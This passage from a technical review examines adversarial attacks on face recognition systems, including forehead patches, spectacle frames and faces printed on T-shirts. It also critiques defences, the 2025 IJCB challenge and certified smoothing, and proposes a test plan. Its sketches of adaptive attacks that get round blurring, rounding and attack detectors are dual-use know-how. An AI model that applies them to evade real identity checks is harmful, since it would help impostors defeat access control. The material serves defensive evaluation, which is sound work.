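Kaznacheev and colleagues used ArcFace's scores to design their forehead patch, then tested a printed version on ten people. Each person walked towards a camera in 60-second videos, indoors and outdoors, turning their head by up to 15 degrees. The researchers compared the frames with photographs from LFW or CelebA, after adding ten reference photographs of each participant. Kaznacheev and colleagues report the share of frames that the system misidentified:

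| Database and lighting | ArcFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|
| LFW, indoors | 63.4% | 92.0% |
| LFW, outdoors | 65.5% | 96.0% |
| CelebA, indoors | 66.6% | 99.1% |
| CelebA, outdoors | 71.6% | 99.4% |

On LFW files, the patch had succeeded 80.7% of the time against ArcFace and 86.4% against FaceNet. The file test counted pairs that fell below a 1:1 threshold, while the video test seems to have counted frames in which somebody else's photograph was the closest match. Those are different events, as the example of images A and B at the office door showed, so the results don't establish that the file test was too pessimistic for one network and too optimistic for the other.

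Misidentification was higher with CelebA than with LFW in all four comparisons. CelebA has about 203,000 photographs and LFW about 13,000, so the results are consistent with a larger gallery making dodging easier in a closed-set search. This evidence is weak, because the two sets differ in other ways and it is unclear from the paper whether the researchers searched them in full.

The FaceNet figures probably overstate the effect of the design. In the file tests, pasting in another person's forehead without any optimisation dodged FaceNet on 68.2% of LFW pairs, but ArcFace on only 5.7%. The video test has no results for a plain patch or a bare forehead.

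Counting only frames can also make an attack look more useful than it is. If a system checks ten frames and needs only one correct match, an attack that prevents a match in 63.4% of frames would keep the person hidden about 1% of the time, assuming the frames are independent. The true figure would be higher because neighbouring frames resemble each other, but a tester should still count whole attempts at the door as well as frames.

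In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) tested a complete commercial camera with its own detector and matcher. Five volunteers each held a phone near their mouth, displaying a pattern computed on three surrogate networks. Each volunteer tested five patterns per method, with five trials per pattern. The camera failed to give the right name in 56% of trials with the better version of the attack and 48% with the other. Patterns from three earlier methods, shown on a phone in the same way, caused failures in 24% to 28% of trials.

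Unlike many other studies, this one checks that the camera still found a face and reports that a black screen, a white screen or a random pattern didn't prevent recognition. It doesn't give counts for these controls or state the camera's match threshold.

Five patterns for each of five people, tried five times, make 125 trials per method, but the effective sample may be only 25. All five published success rates are exact multiples of 4%, which would be an unlikely coincidence if the trials varied independently. Perhaps repeated trials of a pattern always gave the same result, or the researchers counted each pattern once. Either way, the comparison with the best earlier method is 14 successes against 7 out of 25, from only five faces.

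Leonenkova and colleagues also measured how much each method lowered the similarity score on Face++. Methods that lowered it more also succeeded more often at the camera, but the size of the difference on Face++ did not predict the size of the difference at the camera. A drop from 0.784 to 0.755 on Face++ went with a rise in success at the camera from 28% to 56%.

Tests of complete systems are still rare. The survey by Wang and colleagues lists 26 studies that photographed people wearing adversarial items in controlled conditions and then gave the pictures to a network or an online service, but only four that tested phones, payment apps or other finished products in uncontrolled conditions.

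### Is a simulated accessory test conservative?

Researchers call a test on files "physically realizable" if it changes only what a real object could change, such as the area inside a spectacle frame. The sticker, spectacle and mask tests of Tong and colleagues are examples. Such tests are easy to run on thousands of faces, and researchers often argue that they give a conservative estimate, meaning that the system will be at least as robust at a real camera. The intuition, as Sharif and colleagues describe it, is that an attacker who can't fool a system by editing pixels directly will also struggle to do it physically.

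The argument can be made exact. Let S be the set of altered images that the test allows, P the set of images that a real attacker could make the camera produce, and s(x′) the similarity to the victim's template. Then

if P ⊆ S, max s(x′) over P ≤ max s(x′) over S

If no image in S reaches the threshold against the target's template, no real impersonation can succeed. Likewise, if every image in S scores above the threshold against the attacker's own template, no real dodging attempt can succeed.

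The condition P ⊆ S, that the test covers every image an attacker can produce at the camera, may fail in a realistic test. It holds if the attacker may change every pixel freely, because S then contains every image, but such a test is useless because every system fails it. Restricting the changes to a spectacle frame makes the test more realistic but shrinks S. A typical simulation draws the frame on a fixed photograph. A real wearer can also tilt their head, pull a face, stand in shadow or push the glasses down their nose, and the resulting image may lie outside S.

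The test must also find the best image in S, or at least one as good as anything in P. Attackers often use expectation over transformation, which optimises one pattern for its average effect over many simulated angles, distances and lighting levels. If a simulation omits this step, its pattern may work on one file and fail on the next, so the results may understate what a careful attacker can do.

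Even when both conditions hold, the estimate is for a single image, and a real attacker may get several tries. The impersonation that worked on 16.1% of photographs would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. The photographs came from one session and weren't independent, but Sharif and colleagues warn that a success rate like 16.1% might be enough against a door that allows unlimited attempts.

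In other respects a simulation makes the attack easier, because every pixel has exactly the colour requested and the frame stays in place. These advantages may outweigh the omissions, as they seem to have done for impersonation in 2016. A tester has to check whether they do so on another system by trying real objects on at least a sample of people, even if the attack rarely succeeds in simulation.

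### Presented to the camera or injected behind it

ISO/IEC 30107-3, the standard for testing presentation attacks, defines a presentation attack as a presentation to the capture device "with the goal of interfering with the operation of the biometric system" (quoted in Ibsen, Ide and colleagues, 2026, *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems*). Adversarial spectacles worn at a door meet this definition, and so does an ordinary photograph held up to the camera. "Adversarial" describes how someone designed the image, while "presentation" and "injection" describe how it gets into the system.

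| | Shown to the camera | Injected behind the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Computed to exploit the network | patterned spectacles, forehead patch | file with small pixel changes |
| Ordinary likeness of the victim | printed photograph, mask | recorded or generated video of the victim |

An ordinary likeness doesn't exploit any weakness in the embedding. If Emil holds up a good photograph of Marek, a network that matches it to Marek's template is doing what its developers trained it to do. Making the network robust to adversarial examples won't stop this, and better recognition may help the attacker. *Attacking Face Recognition with T-shirts* (Ibsen, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2022) reviews earlier studies in which printed photographs and replayed videos usually matched more than 90% of the time, and systems that recognised real faces better tended to be easier to fool. Two commercial systems accepted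 at most 28.2% of silicone masks when the threshold was set for a false match rate of one in 1,000, and none when it was set for one in 10,000.

In an injection attack, the attacker replaces the camera's video feed with an altered file. This skips printing, lighting and the lens, so the file's small pixel changes can reach the system intact. An upload form allows the same without any tampering with the feed. Tests on altered files are therefore much closer to injection than to attacks worn in front of a camera, but their results can still be misleading if the tests skip face detection and alignment.

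### A face on a T-shirt

Two studies by Ibsen and colleagues show how much can depend on the steps before the embedding. The researchers printed 100 computer-generated faces on T-shirts, and eight people wore them in front of a camera in eight poses, giving 1,608 images. The printed faces are ordinary face images with no adversarial pattern. An attacker might wear a T-shirt printed with Marek's face to a border gate while carrying Marek's passport.

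The 2022 study first tested which faces the software would find. Three open-source detectors found the printed face in more than 99% of images on average in every pose. They also found the wearer's real face in every image taken in the normal pose, and in 97% of images when the wearer had a medical-style face mask on. They usually missed the real face only when wearers covered it with their hands, finding it in 7.6% of those images.

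For the matching test, the researchers cropped out the printed faces and gave them directly to ArcFace and a commercial system. At a false match rate of one in 1,000, ArcFace matched the shirts to the photograph printed on them 98.9% of the time, and the commercial system did so 99.6% of the time. For other pictures of the same generated person, the rates were 92.7% and 96.7%. Those pictures were software-made variations of one face, which may be easier to match than photographs of a real person taken years apart.

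Those rates apply only after the system has chosen the face on the shirt. Suppose a gate uses ArcFace and refuses any image with two faces. In the normal pose, the detectors find both faces in every image, so the attack always fails. If the wearer hides behind their hands, the embedding and threshold stay the same, but multiplying the average rates gives a success rate of roughly 85% against a different picture of the target. At a gate that picks the face with the highest detection score, the result could change with the wearer's pose, because one detector scored the real face slightly higher from the front and the printed one higher when the wearer looked to the side. If the gate has a guard, the guard would presumably notice somebody covering their face with their hands.

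Liveness checks that use only the cropped face do poorly against faces on shirts, because the crop doesn't show that the face is on someone's chest. Ibsen and colleagues tested five of these checks in 2022. When they set the best one so that both error rates were equal, it accepted 12.5% of the shirt faces as real and rejected 12.5% of the real faces.

The 2026 study instead uses the whole picture. It compares the height of the lowest face with the top of the highest person in view, because a real face is near the top of the body and a printed one is further down. This rule separated all the shirt attacks from 152 attack-free images of 19 people. It assumes that only one person is in view, so a child standing in front of a tall parent could look like a T-shirt attack. Even with no errors in 152 images, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as about 2%, or higher because the images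 come from so few people.

### Clothing said to defeat recognition

News reports and sellers often describe a garment or accessory as "fooling facial recognition" without saying which part of the system failed. The camera's software may find no person, find a person but no face, or find the face and fail to match it. Any of these failures can prevent someone from being identified in a crowd, but a door that unlocks by face recognition stays locked if the software finds no face.

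A well-known adversarial T-shirt from 2020 belongs to the first group. Ibsen and colleagues report that it succeeded 57% of the time against YOLOv2, software that finds people in pictures. That figure doesn't measure face matching, and a camera that looks for faces directly may not use a person detector. Sharif and colleagues also tried to hide faces from the Viola–Jones face detector, then widely used. They succeeded only by editing image files, on 19 of 20 photographs and on all 20 after adding accessories such as a wig and a winter hat.

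Their printed spectacle frames were tested by three people on the researchers' own classifiers. The only commercial system in the paper, Face++, was trained for the experiment on ten people and received edited image files. Boing Boing (2016) overstated these results when it reported that the printed glasses could fool "industrial-strength" systems, including Alibaba's payment service, with up to 100% success.

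Paganini (2026), in *Project noRecognition*, reports that researchers tested 31 million patterns meant to disrupt surveillance software, with promising results but "significant gaps between simulation and real-world use". A count that large describes a computer search, so it doesn't show how many people wore a pattern in front of a camera.

To judge a claim like this, a reader needs to know the system and its version, the match threshold, how many people took part and how many separate attempts they made. The type of camera also matters, because many access-control systems use near-infrared light, in which printed colours can look quite different. Cohen and Sharif note in *Accessorize in the Dark* that the robustness of such systems was unknown before their study.

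Small demonstrations give only a rough estimate of how often an attack works. A garment that works in five attempts out of five could still have a true success rate as low as 55%. The same people should also try a plain version of the garment, since a hood or a high collar may be enough to prevent recognition by itself.

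## How should a claimed defence be tested?

Developers try to defend face recognition systems against adversarial examples by retraining the network, cleaning up each image, rejecting suspicious images, or proving a limit on how far an altered image can move the embedding. A claim that a defence stops 95% of attacks covers only the attacks the testers tried. To find out whether the defence would stop a capable attacker, a tester needs an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of that defence.

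### Why saved attack images aren't enough

Suppose a defence blurs each probe by replacing every pixel value with the average of itself and its left and right neighbours. An attacker who doesn't know about the blur changes the values along a row by +8 and −8 alternately. The blur shrinks these changes to less than 3 steps, and the attack probably fails. But raising every value in the row by 8 uses the same ℓ∞ budget, and the blur leaves that change intact. If the attacker includes the blur when calculating the gradient, the attack will tend to produce smooth patterns like this one, because they now have the largest effect on the score.

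A test with saved images would have found only the failure, because nobody chose those images to get past the blur.

An adaptive attack can also fail because of a mistake in the attack. An attacker with full access can always use a transferred image, so a white-box success rate below the transfer rate means the white-box attack isn't working properly. With an unlimited budget, an impersonator could replace the whole picture with the victim's photograph, so if the success rate doesn't approach 100% as the budget grows, the attack is probably failing to find images that would work.

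### Four defences and the tests that could break them

| Defence | What it changes | Test that could show it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | how strongly the embedding reacts to pixel changes | longer attacks, other norms, and accessories such as glasses |
| Image transformation | the image that reaches the network | an attack computed through the transformation |
| Detection | whether the system accepts the image for comparison | one attack aimed at the detector and the matcher together |
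| Certified bound | the proven limit on how far the embedding moves | attacks inside the limit to find coding errors, and attacks the proof doesn't cover |

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the network at every training step and then adjusts its weights to undo the damage. For two photographs x and r of the same person, the training minimises

the largest D(x′, r) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

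while other terms keep different people apart. Finding the exact maximum is too hard, so the developer uses whatever a short attack finds. The network may therefore still be weak against longer attacks or other kinds of change. Kilany and Mahfouz note that such training protects against specific attacks but leaves networks vulnerable to others, and *RobFR* found larger gains under the norm used in training than under another norm.

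Image transformations can be used as a defence without retraining the model. Mahmoudifar tested JPEG compression, blurring, a median filter and rounding pixel values to fewer levels against two gradient attacks. JPEG compression at quality 50 gave the best overall trade-off, but the median filter preserved accuracy on ordinary faces slightly better. Mahmoudifar warns that tests with non-adaptive attacks can overestimate robustness.

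Rounding makes a defence look especially strong because the rounded output changes in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide a simple gradient attack. The attacker can get around this by applying the rounding when computing the score but ignoring it when computing the gradient. If the transformation is random, the attacker can get around it by averaging the gradient over many random draws.

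Massoli and colleagues built a detector that measures, at each of 16 stages of the network, the distance from an image's internal vector to a typical vector for each of 500 people. A small second network then uses these 8,000 distances to classify the image as an attack or not. The researchers trained the detector on attacks against a classifier and report that it also caught attacks on nearest-neighbour matching. Those attacks were designed only to imitate another person's vector, not to evade the detector.

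To impersonate someone with template b, an adaptive attacker would instead minimise

‖f(x′) − b‖² + λ · h(x′)

where h is the detector's suspicion score and λ sets how much effort goes into avoiding detection. The tester should try several values of λ and count only images that pass both checks. Massoli and colleagues themselves point out that many earlier detectors turned out to be possible to bypass.

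### The 2025 IJCB challenge

The largest recent comparison of defences for face recognition was a competition at the 2025 International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB). Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*. One track was for detectors, and the other, called resilience, was for recognition systems that keep working under attack. Ten teams requested the data, and the organisers published results for the best five.

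The organisers used an ArcFace network as the surrogate for their attacks and didn't include it among the systems under test. The participants received ordinary photographs from CelebA and LFW, along with versions altered by ten attacks:

- four relatives of the basic iterative method, and the method itself
- the Carlini and Wagner attack and an older method of the same general type, L-BFGS
- DeepFool, which looks for the nearest decision boundary
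- JSMA, which changes the most influential pixels
- an evolutionary search that needs no gradient

The private test used passport-style photographs, with 11,000 same-person pairs and 100,000 different-person pairs. Four methods produced 44,000 dodging attempts, and two of them also produced 220,000 impersonation attempts. SI-FGSM computes gradients on several scaled copies of the image, and PI-FGSM concentrates its changes in patches. The other two methods don't use a network. One draws a grid of black lines over the face, and the other alters the most significant bits of the pixel values, which visibly damages the image.

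The paper calls the four test attacks unseen, but PI-FGSM is also on the training list. Elsewhere it mentions three unseen attacks, which matches the training and test lists. SI-FGSM was new to the participants but belongs to the same family as several of the training attacks.

The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack image a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean image.

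| Entry | Attacks missed | Clean images flagged | Area under the curve | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioLab-0 | 0.19% | 3.47% | 0.9995 | 7 |
| BioLab-1 | 0.16% | 16.98% | 0.9992 | 12 |
| Team-Roma | 8.73% | 0.43% | 0.9888 | 12 |
| Polish Samurai | 0.49% | 15.21% | 0.9967 | 13 |
| SaeidUCC | 100% | 0% | 0.4661 | 16 |

The organisers ranked the entries on these three measures and a fourth, the F1 score, then added up the ranks. SaeidUCC's detector labelled every image as clean, so it raised no false alarms and ranked first on that measure. The two BioLab entries share a design but differ in training time and threshold, which shows how much the threshold affects the ranking.

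The winning detector learned to recognise each of the ten training attacks separately and added up the scores. It also did well on the new attacks, which is evidence that it generalises. The grid attack was the hardest to detect. Team-Roma's area under the curve fell to 0.773 on it, while the BioLab and Polish Samurai detectors stayed above 0.93.

For the resilience track, the organisers reported each system's equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where FMR and FNMR are equal. Team-Roma won with an EER of 25.93% under attack and an attack success rate (ASR) of 30.84%. It blurred each image before passing it to a FaceNet network. Gradient Ascent took second and third place with two similar entries that used a restoration network to remove noise. SaeidUCC used adversarial training. The table gives the ASR and then the EER, and leaves out Gradient Ascent's second entry.

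| Attack | Team-Roma | Gradient Ascent-0 | SaeidUCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (EER only) | 4.11% | 12.90% | 39.24% |
| Dodging, black grid | 71.09% / 24.17% | 73.15% / 30.09% | 53.83% / 42.82% |
| Dodging, altered bits | 81.75% / 22.89% | 99.95% / 50.65% | 94.98% / 55.49% |
| Dodging, PI-FGSM | 40.63% / 11.68% | 27.57% / 16.65% | 41.15% / 39.74% |
| Dodging, SI-FGSM | 14.00% / 6.46% | 20.81% / 15.03% | 41.30% / 39.78% |
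| Impersonation, PI-FGSM | 19.84% / 7.09% | 13.87% / 13.04% | 46.82% / 41.09% |
| Impersonation, SI-FGSM | 6.10% / 4.48% | 10.86% / 12.45% | 47.08% / 41.15% |

### What the challenge can't tell us

The organisers chose the attacks before the defences existed, and nobody then attacked the submitted systems. The challenge therefore measured resistance to attacks transferred from one ArcFace network and to two kinds of image damage. Tremoço and colleagues credit Team-Roma's blur with stopping most SI-FGSM attacks, but they don't report results for the same network without it. The attack may instead have transferred poorly from ArcFace to FaceNet. Testing Team-Roma's system with the blur off, then turning it back on and attacking the system through it, would separate the blur's effect from poor transfer.

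The ranking formula also has a serious flaw. The organisers combined the two rates as

robustness score = (1 − EER) × (1 − ASR)

which gives Team-Roma 0.51. On the grid attack, SaeidUCC came first with 0.264, although its EER on clean images was 39.24%. At the corresponding threshold, it would accept about four strangers in ten, and a system that lenient will also accept many genuine users whose faces are partly covered.

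A system that tossed a coin for every pair would have an EER and an ASR of 50% each, for a score of 0.25. That score would rank it first on the altered bits, second on the grid and ahead of SaeidUCC overall. Evaluators would spot such a system if they set every system to the same FMR on clean images and then compared FNMR and ASR.

The overall ASR depends on how the organisers weighted the attacks. Team-Roma's six rates average 38.9% if attacks are weighted equally and about 19% if altered pairs are weighted equally. Neither average matches the published 30.84%.

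The entries didn't start from equal positions either. The paper states that all models were trained only on the supplied data, but it also says that Team-Roma's network was pretrained on CASIA-WebFace, a large face dataset. SaeidUCC's network could barely recognise unaltered faces, so its result doesn't show that adversarial training fails.

Tremoço and colleagues also conclude that dodging did more damage than impersonation for every team, but SaeidUCC's scores show the opposite for the two attacks used for both goals. The other entries fit the pattern, which agrees with earlier transfer tests.

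A second round could fix the main weakness if the organisers froze the submitted systems, gave an attack team full access to them, and scored each system on the strongest attack found against it.

### What exactly a certificate guarantees

A certificate is a proof that no change smaller than a stated radius can alter a particular result. Many certificates rely on randomized smoothing, in which the system adds random noise to many copies of an image, processes them and combines the results. Two nearly identical images produce nearly the same distribution of noisy copies, so their combined results can't differ much.

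*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) developed the method for classifiers, where it returns the most common answer. Later researchers adapted it to comparisons between images. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, studied networks that link images with text. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) covers perceptual hashes, which are short codes for finding copies of a picture. Wu, Zhang and Huang (2022), in *RetrievalGuard*, searched galleries of product photographs. Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, matched pictures of birds and everyday objects to averaged templates.

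All four certificates limit the ℓ2 norm of the change, but they guarantee different things. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33.

| Source | What the change can't alter | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | a score: the cosine between the clean and altered embeddings stays at least 0.5 | σ(Φ⁻¹(S) − 0.674), where S is the average similarity of noisy copies to the original, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 |
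| *Double Down on Defense* | a 1:1 decision: a match stays a match | σΦ⁻¹(p), where p is a lower limit on the share of noisy copies that match |
| Wu and colleagues | a gallery rank: the nearest image still has the right label | 2σΦ⁻¹(½ + d/8), where d is how much closer the nearest right image is than the nearest wrong one |
| Pautov and colleagues | a gallery rank: the nearest template stays nearest | γ/L, where γ is the distance to the border between the two nearest templates and L limits the embedding's movement |

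A defence may guarantee a minimum similarity between clean and altered embeddings that is too low to guarantee a match. Suppose Ana's clean probe has a cosine similarity of 0.70 to her template, an angle of about 46°. If the defence guarantees a similarity of at least 0.5 between her clean and altered embeddings, the two can still be 60° apart, which could lower her similarity to the template to −0.27. Keeping her above a match threshold of 0.40 would require a guarantee of about 0.93.

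A gallery certificate, unlike a 1:1 certificate, depends on who else is enrolled. Each new person's template may be closer than the nearest existing wrong template, which would shrink d and the certified radius.

Pautov and colleagues' formula for γ needs correcting before use. It divides by twice the squared distance between the two templates, but the correct divisor is twice the distance. If the templates are less than 1 apart, as those of two lookalikes could be, the printed formula gives too large a radius.

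### A worked certificate for a cosine threshold

Let g(x) be the average embedding of many noisy copies of image x. Pautov and colleagues prove that if every individual embedding has length 1, then

‖g(x′) − g(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖, where L = √(2/π) / σ ≈ 0.80/σ

for any network. Suppose the system accepts a probe when its dot product with a unit-length template t is at least τ. An image change of size r can lower that score by at most L · r, so an accepted probe stays accepted while

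r < (t · g(x) − τ) / L

With pixel values from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.25, L is about 3.19. If Ana's smoothed score is 0.60 and the threshold is 0.40, the certified radius is 0.20/3.19 ≈ 0.063, or an ℓ2 norm of about 16 on the 255-step scale. The certificate therefore covers a change of almost 16 steps to one pixel value, or of only about 0.08 steps to each of the 37,632 values in a crop of 112 by 112 pixels. This is a small fraction of the 0.5 to 0.9 steps per value that the attacks in *RobFR* typically needed.

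The average g(x) usually has a length below 1. Rescaling it to length 1 can only raise a positive score, so the guarantee that Ana stays accepted still holds. But rescaling could also lift a stranger's score over the threshold, so a guarantee that the stranger stays rejected no longer holds. A guarantee against impersonation therefore needs either the unscaled score or a proof that g(x) can't become too short.

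A system can average only a finite number of copies, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. With 10,000 copies, a standard statistical bound puts the true score at no less than 0.563 with 99.9% confidence, which reduces the radius to 0.051.

Counting match decisions can give a much larger radius. If at least 99% of noisy copies match Ana's template, the formula from *Double Down on Defense* gives a radius of 0.25 × 2.33 ≈ 0.58, or about 0.76 steps per pixel value, which is within the range of real attacks. But noise with σ = 0.25 has a standard deviation of 64 steps, and an ordinary face network may not recognise 99% of photographs this noisy at a strict threshold.

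Smoothing's main drawback is that the noise needed for a larger certified radius also makes ordinary images harder to recognise. Wu and colleagues found this trade-off on product images, though training on noisy images reduced the loss of accuracy. With 100,000 noisy copies, their method took about three minutes per image and still couldn't certify about 4% of the images that the system matched correctly. With 10,000 copies, that share was 14%. Pautov and colleagues' method took about 4.7 seconds with 100,000 copies and failed to reach a decision on 1.2% to 3.8% of images. None of these figures measures how many genuine users a face recognition system would wrongly reject.

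### Certificates without noise, and estimates that aren't certificates

A developer can also build the network from layers that each have a known limit on how much they amplify a change. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a network can provide a certificate after processing the image once. *LipSim* (2023) uses this approach to compare images by cosine similarity, though it measures how similar two pictures look, not whether they show the same person. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) proposes training that encourages a low limit in systems that choose the nearest prototype. This training doesn't prove a limit, so the developer still has to calculate it afterwards.

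Training templates to lie far apart isn't enough either, because a small change to the input may still move its embedding across a wide gap (Yang, Guo and colleagues, *Towards Certified Robustness of Metric Learning*, 2020). *Provably Robust Metric Learning* (2020) certifies nearest-neighbour matching with learned distances, but only for linear transformations of the input, and leaves deep networks for future work.

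Random noise rarely points in the direction that moves an embedding fastest, so measuring sensitivity with it does not certify robustness, though it can appear to. *Envisage* (2026), a paper on previewing the results of nose surgery, added noise to 51 photographs and measured how far the ArcFace embeddings moved. It concluded that changes with an ℓ2 norm of up to about 10,000 steps would shift the cosine by at most about 0.12. By that estimate, a typical *RobFR* attack, with a norm of about 155, would shift it by about 0.002, yet real attacks of that size change match decisions. The comparison is rough, because *Envisage* altered only part of each face.

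*Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues, 2022) certified face recognition networks against changes in pose, age, gender, smile and glasses. The changes were made with an image generator, within a limit on how far its internal description of the face could move. The guarantee covers only faces that the generator can produce, and it applies to which identity ranks first, not to whether a score passes a 1:1 threshold.

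A tester can check any certificate by attacking inside its radius, where a single success would mean there is a mistake in the proof or the code. The tester should also check which changes the certificate doesn't cover. Changing every pixel value in a 112 by 112 crop by 8 steps has an ℓ2 norm of about 6.1 on the 0-to-1 scale, nearly a hundred times the radius in Ana's first example. A certificate for the aligned crop also doesn't cover changes that make the face detector choose a different crop.

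### What a detector does to the whole system

A genuine user has to pass both the detector and the matcher. If the detector flags a share a of clean images and its errors are independent of the matcher's, the share of genuine users rejected is

1 − (1 − a)(1 − FNMR)

Adding the winning IJCB detector, which has a false alarm rate of 3.47%, to a system with an FNMR of 2% would raise the share of genuine users rejected to 5.4%. A border gate with 10,000 genuine travellers a day would turn away about 540 of them instead of 200.

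If one image in 10,000 were an attack, most of the detector's alarms would be false. In a million images, it would catch almost all of the 100 attacks but also flag about 34,700 clean images, nearly 350 for every attack caught. The challenge results did not show this problem because the detection test contained far more attacks, about one altered image for every two clean ones, judging by the published F1 scores.

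An impersonator also has to pass both checks, but multiplying two separately measured rates can give the wrong success rate. If 30% of altered images match the victim and the detector misses 10% of all altered images, the product is 3%. The true share that passes both could be anything from zero to 10%, depending on how many of the matching images the detector misses. The challenge scored detectors and recognition systems in separate tracks, so it doesn't provide the combined rate for any pairing of the two.

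Whether a detector prevents dodging depends on what happens to the images it flags. If a camera searching for banned visitors discards flagged images, a visitor can avoid the search by setting off the detector on purpose. Sending flagged images to a guard avoids this, but the guard must also handle the false alarms. Kilany and Mahfouz describe defences that clean only the flagged images before matching, aiming to avoid high false rejection rates by leaving unaltered images alone. Any attack that the detector misses then reaches the matcher uncleaned.

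The operator should also compare the detector with a simpler change that rejects just as many genuine users, such as a stricter threshold. In the earlier bell-curve example for *RobFR*, raising the threshold from 0.342 to 0.409 increases FNMR from 2% to 5.4%. An average impersonator must then turn the embedding by 23° instead of 19°. A detector is worth adding only if it stops more adaptive attacks than that stricter threshold does.

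## How should a deployed verification or identification system be tested?

Most certificates and official tests for face recognition systems cover ordinary errors, photographs and masks held up to a camera, or video fed into the system to bypass the camera. A system can pass them all without being tested on images computed to exploit its network, so the operator usually has to arrange that test.

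### What official tests and rules cover

NIST has divided its face tests into the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) and the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE). FRTE contains the 1:1 and 1:N accuracy tests, according to Biometric Update's *NIST splits FRVT into face biometrics and facial analysis evaluations*. FATE covers software that analyses images, for example to judge their quality or detect morphs. Developers can enter new software in most tracks every four months, according to NIST's web page *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016, last updated April 2025). Tremoço and colleagues note that FATE includes presentation attacks but doesn't explicitly address adversarial machine learning.

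The international standard ISO/IEC 19795-1 excludes deliberate attacks, and ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers only attacks shown to the camera. CEN/TS 18099, a European specification from November 2024, covers only injection attacks. Its scope, given in iTeh Standards' *Biometric data injection attack detection*, doesn't mention adversarial examples, although the injected data could well be adversarial.

ISO's *Biometric data injection attack detection* lists an international standard on injection attacks as a working draft, and Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) reports that ISO plans to publish it in 2027. Meanwhile, iBeta, a testing laboratory, offers tests against the European specification.

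Some rules also set pass marks. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which apply to US government online services, set them for checking new applicants' identities. In a 1:1 comparison, FMR can be at most one in 10,000 and FNMR at most one in 100. In a search for duplicate applications, FPIR can be at most one in 1,000. Remote face checks must accept fewer than 7% of presentation attacks. Providers must also look for forged or injected images and record how many of their test forgeries got through, but the guidelines set no maximum for that number.

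The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops sign-in standards, certifies face checks for remote identity verification. Its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) requires testing 14 kinds of presentation attack on 15 people. The system may accept at most 7% of attacks of any one kind and 4% overall.

These pass marks apply to attackers who want the system to accept them as someone else. They set no limit on dodging, or even on how often a search may miss an enrolled person in ordinary use, so they are of little help for testing a watch-list.

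Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts to exploit their weaknesses, and it lists adversarial examples among the attacks to address where appropriate. Remote biometric identification counts as high-risk under the Act, but that category excludes 1:1 checks that only confirm a claimed identity. Article 15 doesn't prescribe any particular attack, perturbation budget or pass mark, and this duty had not yet taken effect in October 2026.

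| Programme or rule | What it covers | Adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| FRTE | accuracy on ordinary photographs | outside the test |
| FATE | image analysis, including morphs and presentation attacks | not explicitly addressed |
| ISO/IEC 19795-1 | ordinary error rates | excluded with all other deliberate attacks |
| ISO/IEC 30107-3 | presentation attacks | covered if someone shows one to the camera |
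| CEN/TS 18099 | injection attacks | not named in its scope, but could be the injected file |
| NIST's identity guidelines | ordinary errors, presentation and injection attacks | not named in the biometric requirements |
| FIDO certification | ordinary errors and presentation attacks | no separate pass mark |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | a general duty to resist attacks | named |

Both NIST and the FIDO Alliance warn against treating a low false match rate as protection from attackers. The FIDO Alliance explains that the false accept rate describes impostors who simply show their own face, without trying to fool the system. NIST's volume on signing in to existing accounts gives this limitation as one reason for allowing face recognition only together with a physical device that the user holds.

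### A test plan, in order

Testers have to make most of the following choices before the first attack, because if they choose afterwards, they can pick whichever version of the result looks best.

1. Write down the decision the system makes and the harm a wrong one causes. A bank that accepts an impostor may lose money, while a stadium that acts on a false alert stops an innocent visitor. The harm determines which error matters most and how rare it has to be.

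2. Describe the attacker. Do they want to dodge or impersonate, and can they choose the victim? Are they enrolled themselves? Can they upload a file, or must they stand in front of a camera? CEN/TS 18099 has a scheme for rating how hard an attack is, which also considers the attacker's time, expertise, equipment and knowledge of the product.

3. Freeze the system. The record should include the versions of the face detector, alignment step, liveness check and network, along with the rule for making templates. FIDO Alliance requires suppliers of software-only systems to set up a separate copy for the test and give the laboratory exclusive access to it.

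4. Use the threshold that the operator uses. The FIDO rules require the same fixed threshold for false accepts and false rejects, which prevents a supplier from measuring each at a different, more flattering setting.

5. Enrol a realistic population. For its duplicate searches, NIST requires a test gallery at least 90% as large as the real one. It also requires providers to assess performance with users, devices and conditions similar to those in operation.

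6. Choose the attacks. Plain accessories and images transferred from other networks are cheap and give a useful comparison. The set also needs an adaptive attack on the complete system, by people who know how the liveness check and any other defences work. Give them a stated amount of time, and report it.

7. Define success in terms of the decision. "The bank accepts the attacker as the chosen victim within five tries" is a usable definition. A fall in the similarity score isn't enough.

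8. Measure the clean baseline with the same cameras and, where possible, the same people. Otherwise a dim lamp could look like a successful dodging attack.

9. Report counts as well as percentages, with the number of people behind them. List failures to detect a face, liveness rejections and low similarity scores separately, and include attacks that the testers abandoned.

A test on an online service can't fully follow step 3, so it also needs the repeated control images described earlier.

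### A 1:1 identity check

Suppose a bank lets people open accounts online. The customer photographs a passport and takes a selfie. The software checks that the selfie shows a live person and compares it with the passport photograph, using a threshold with an FMR of one in 10,000. Customers get five tries.

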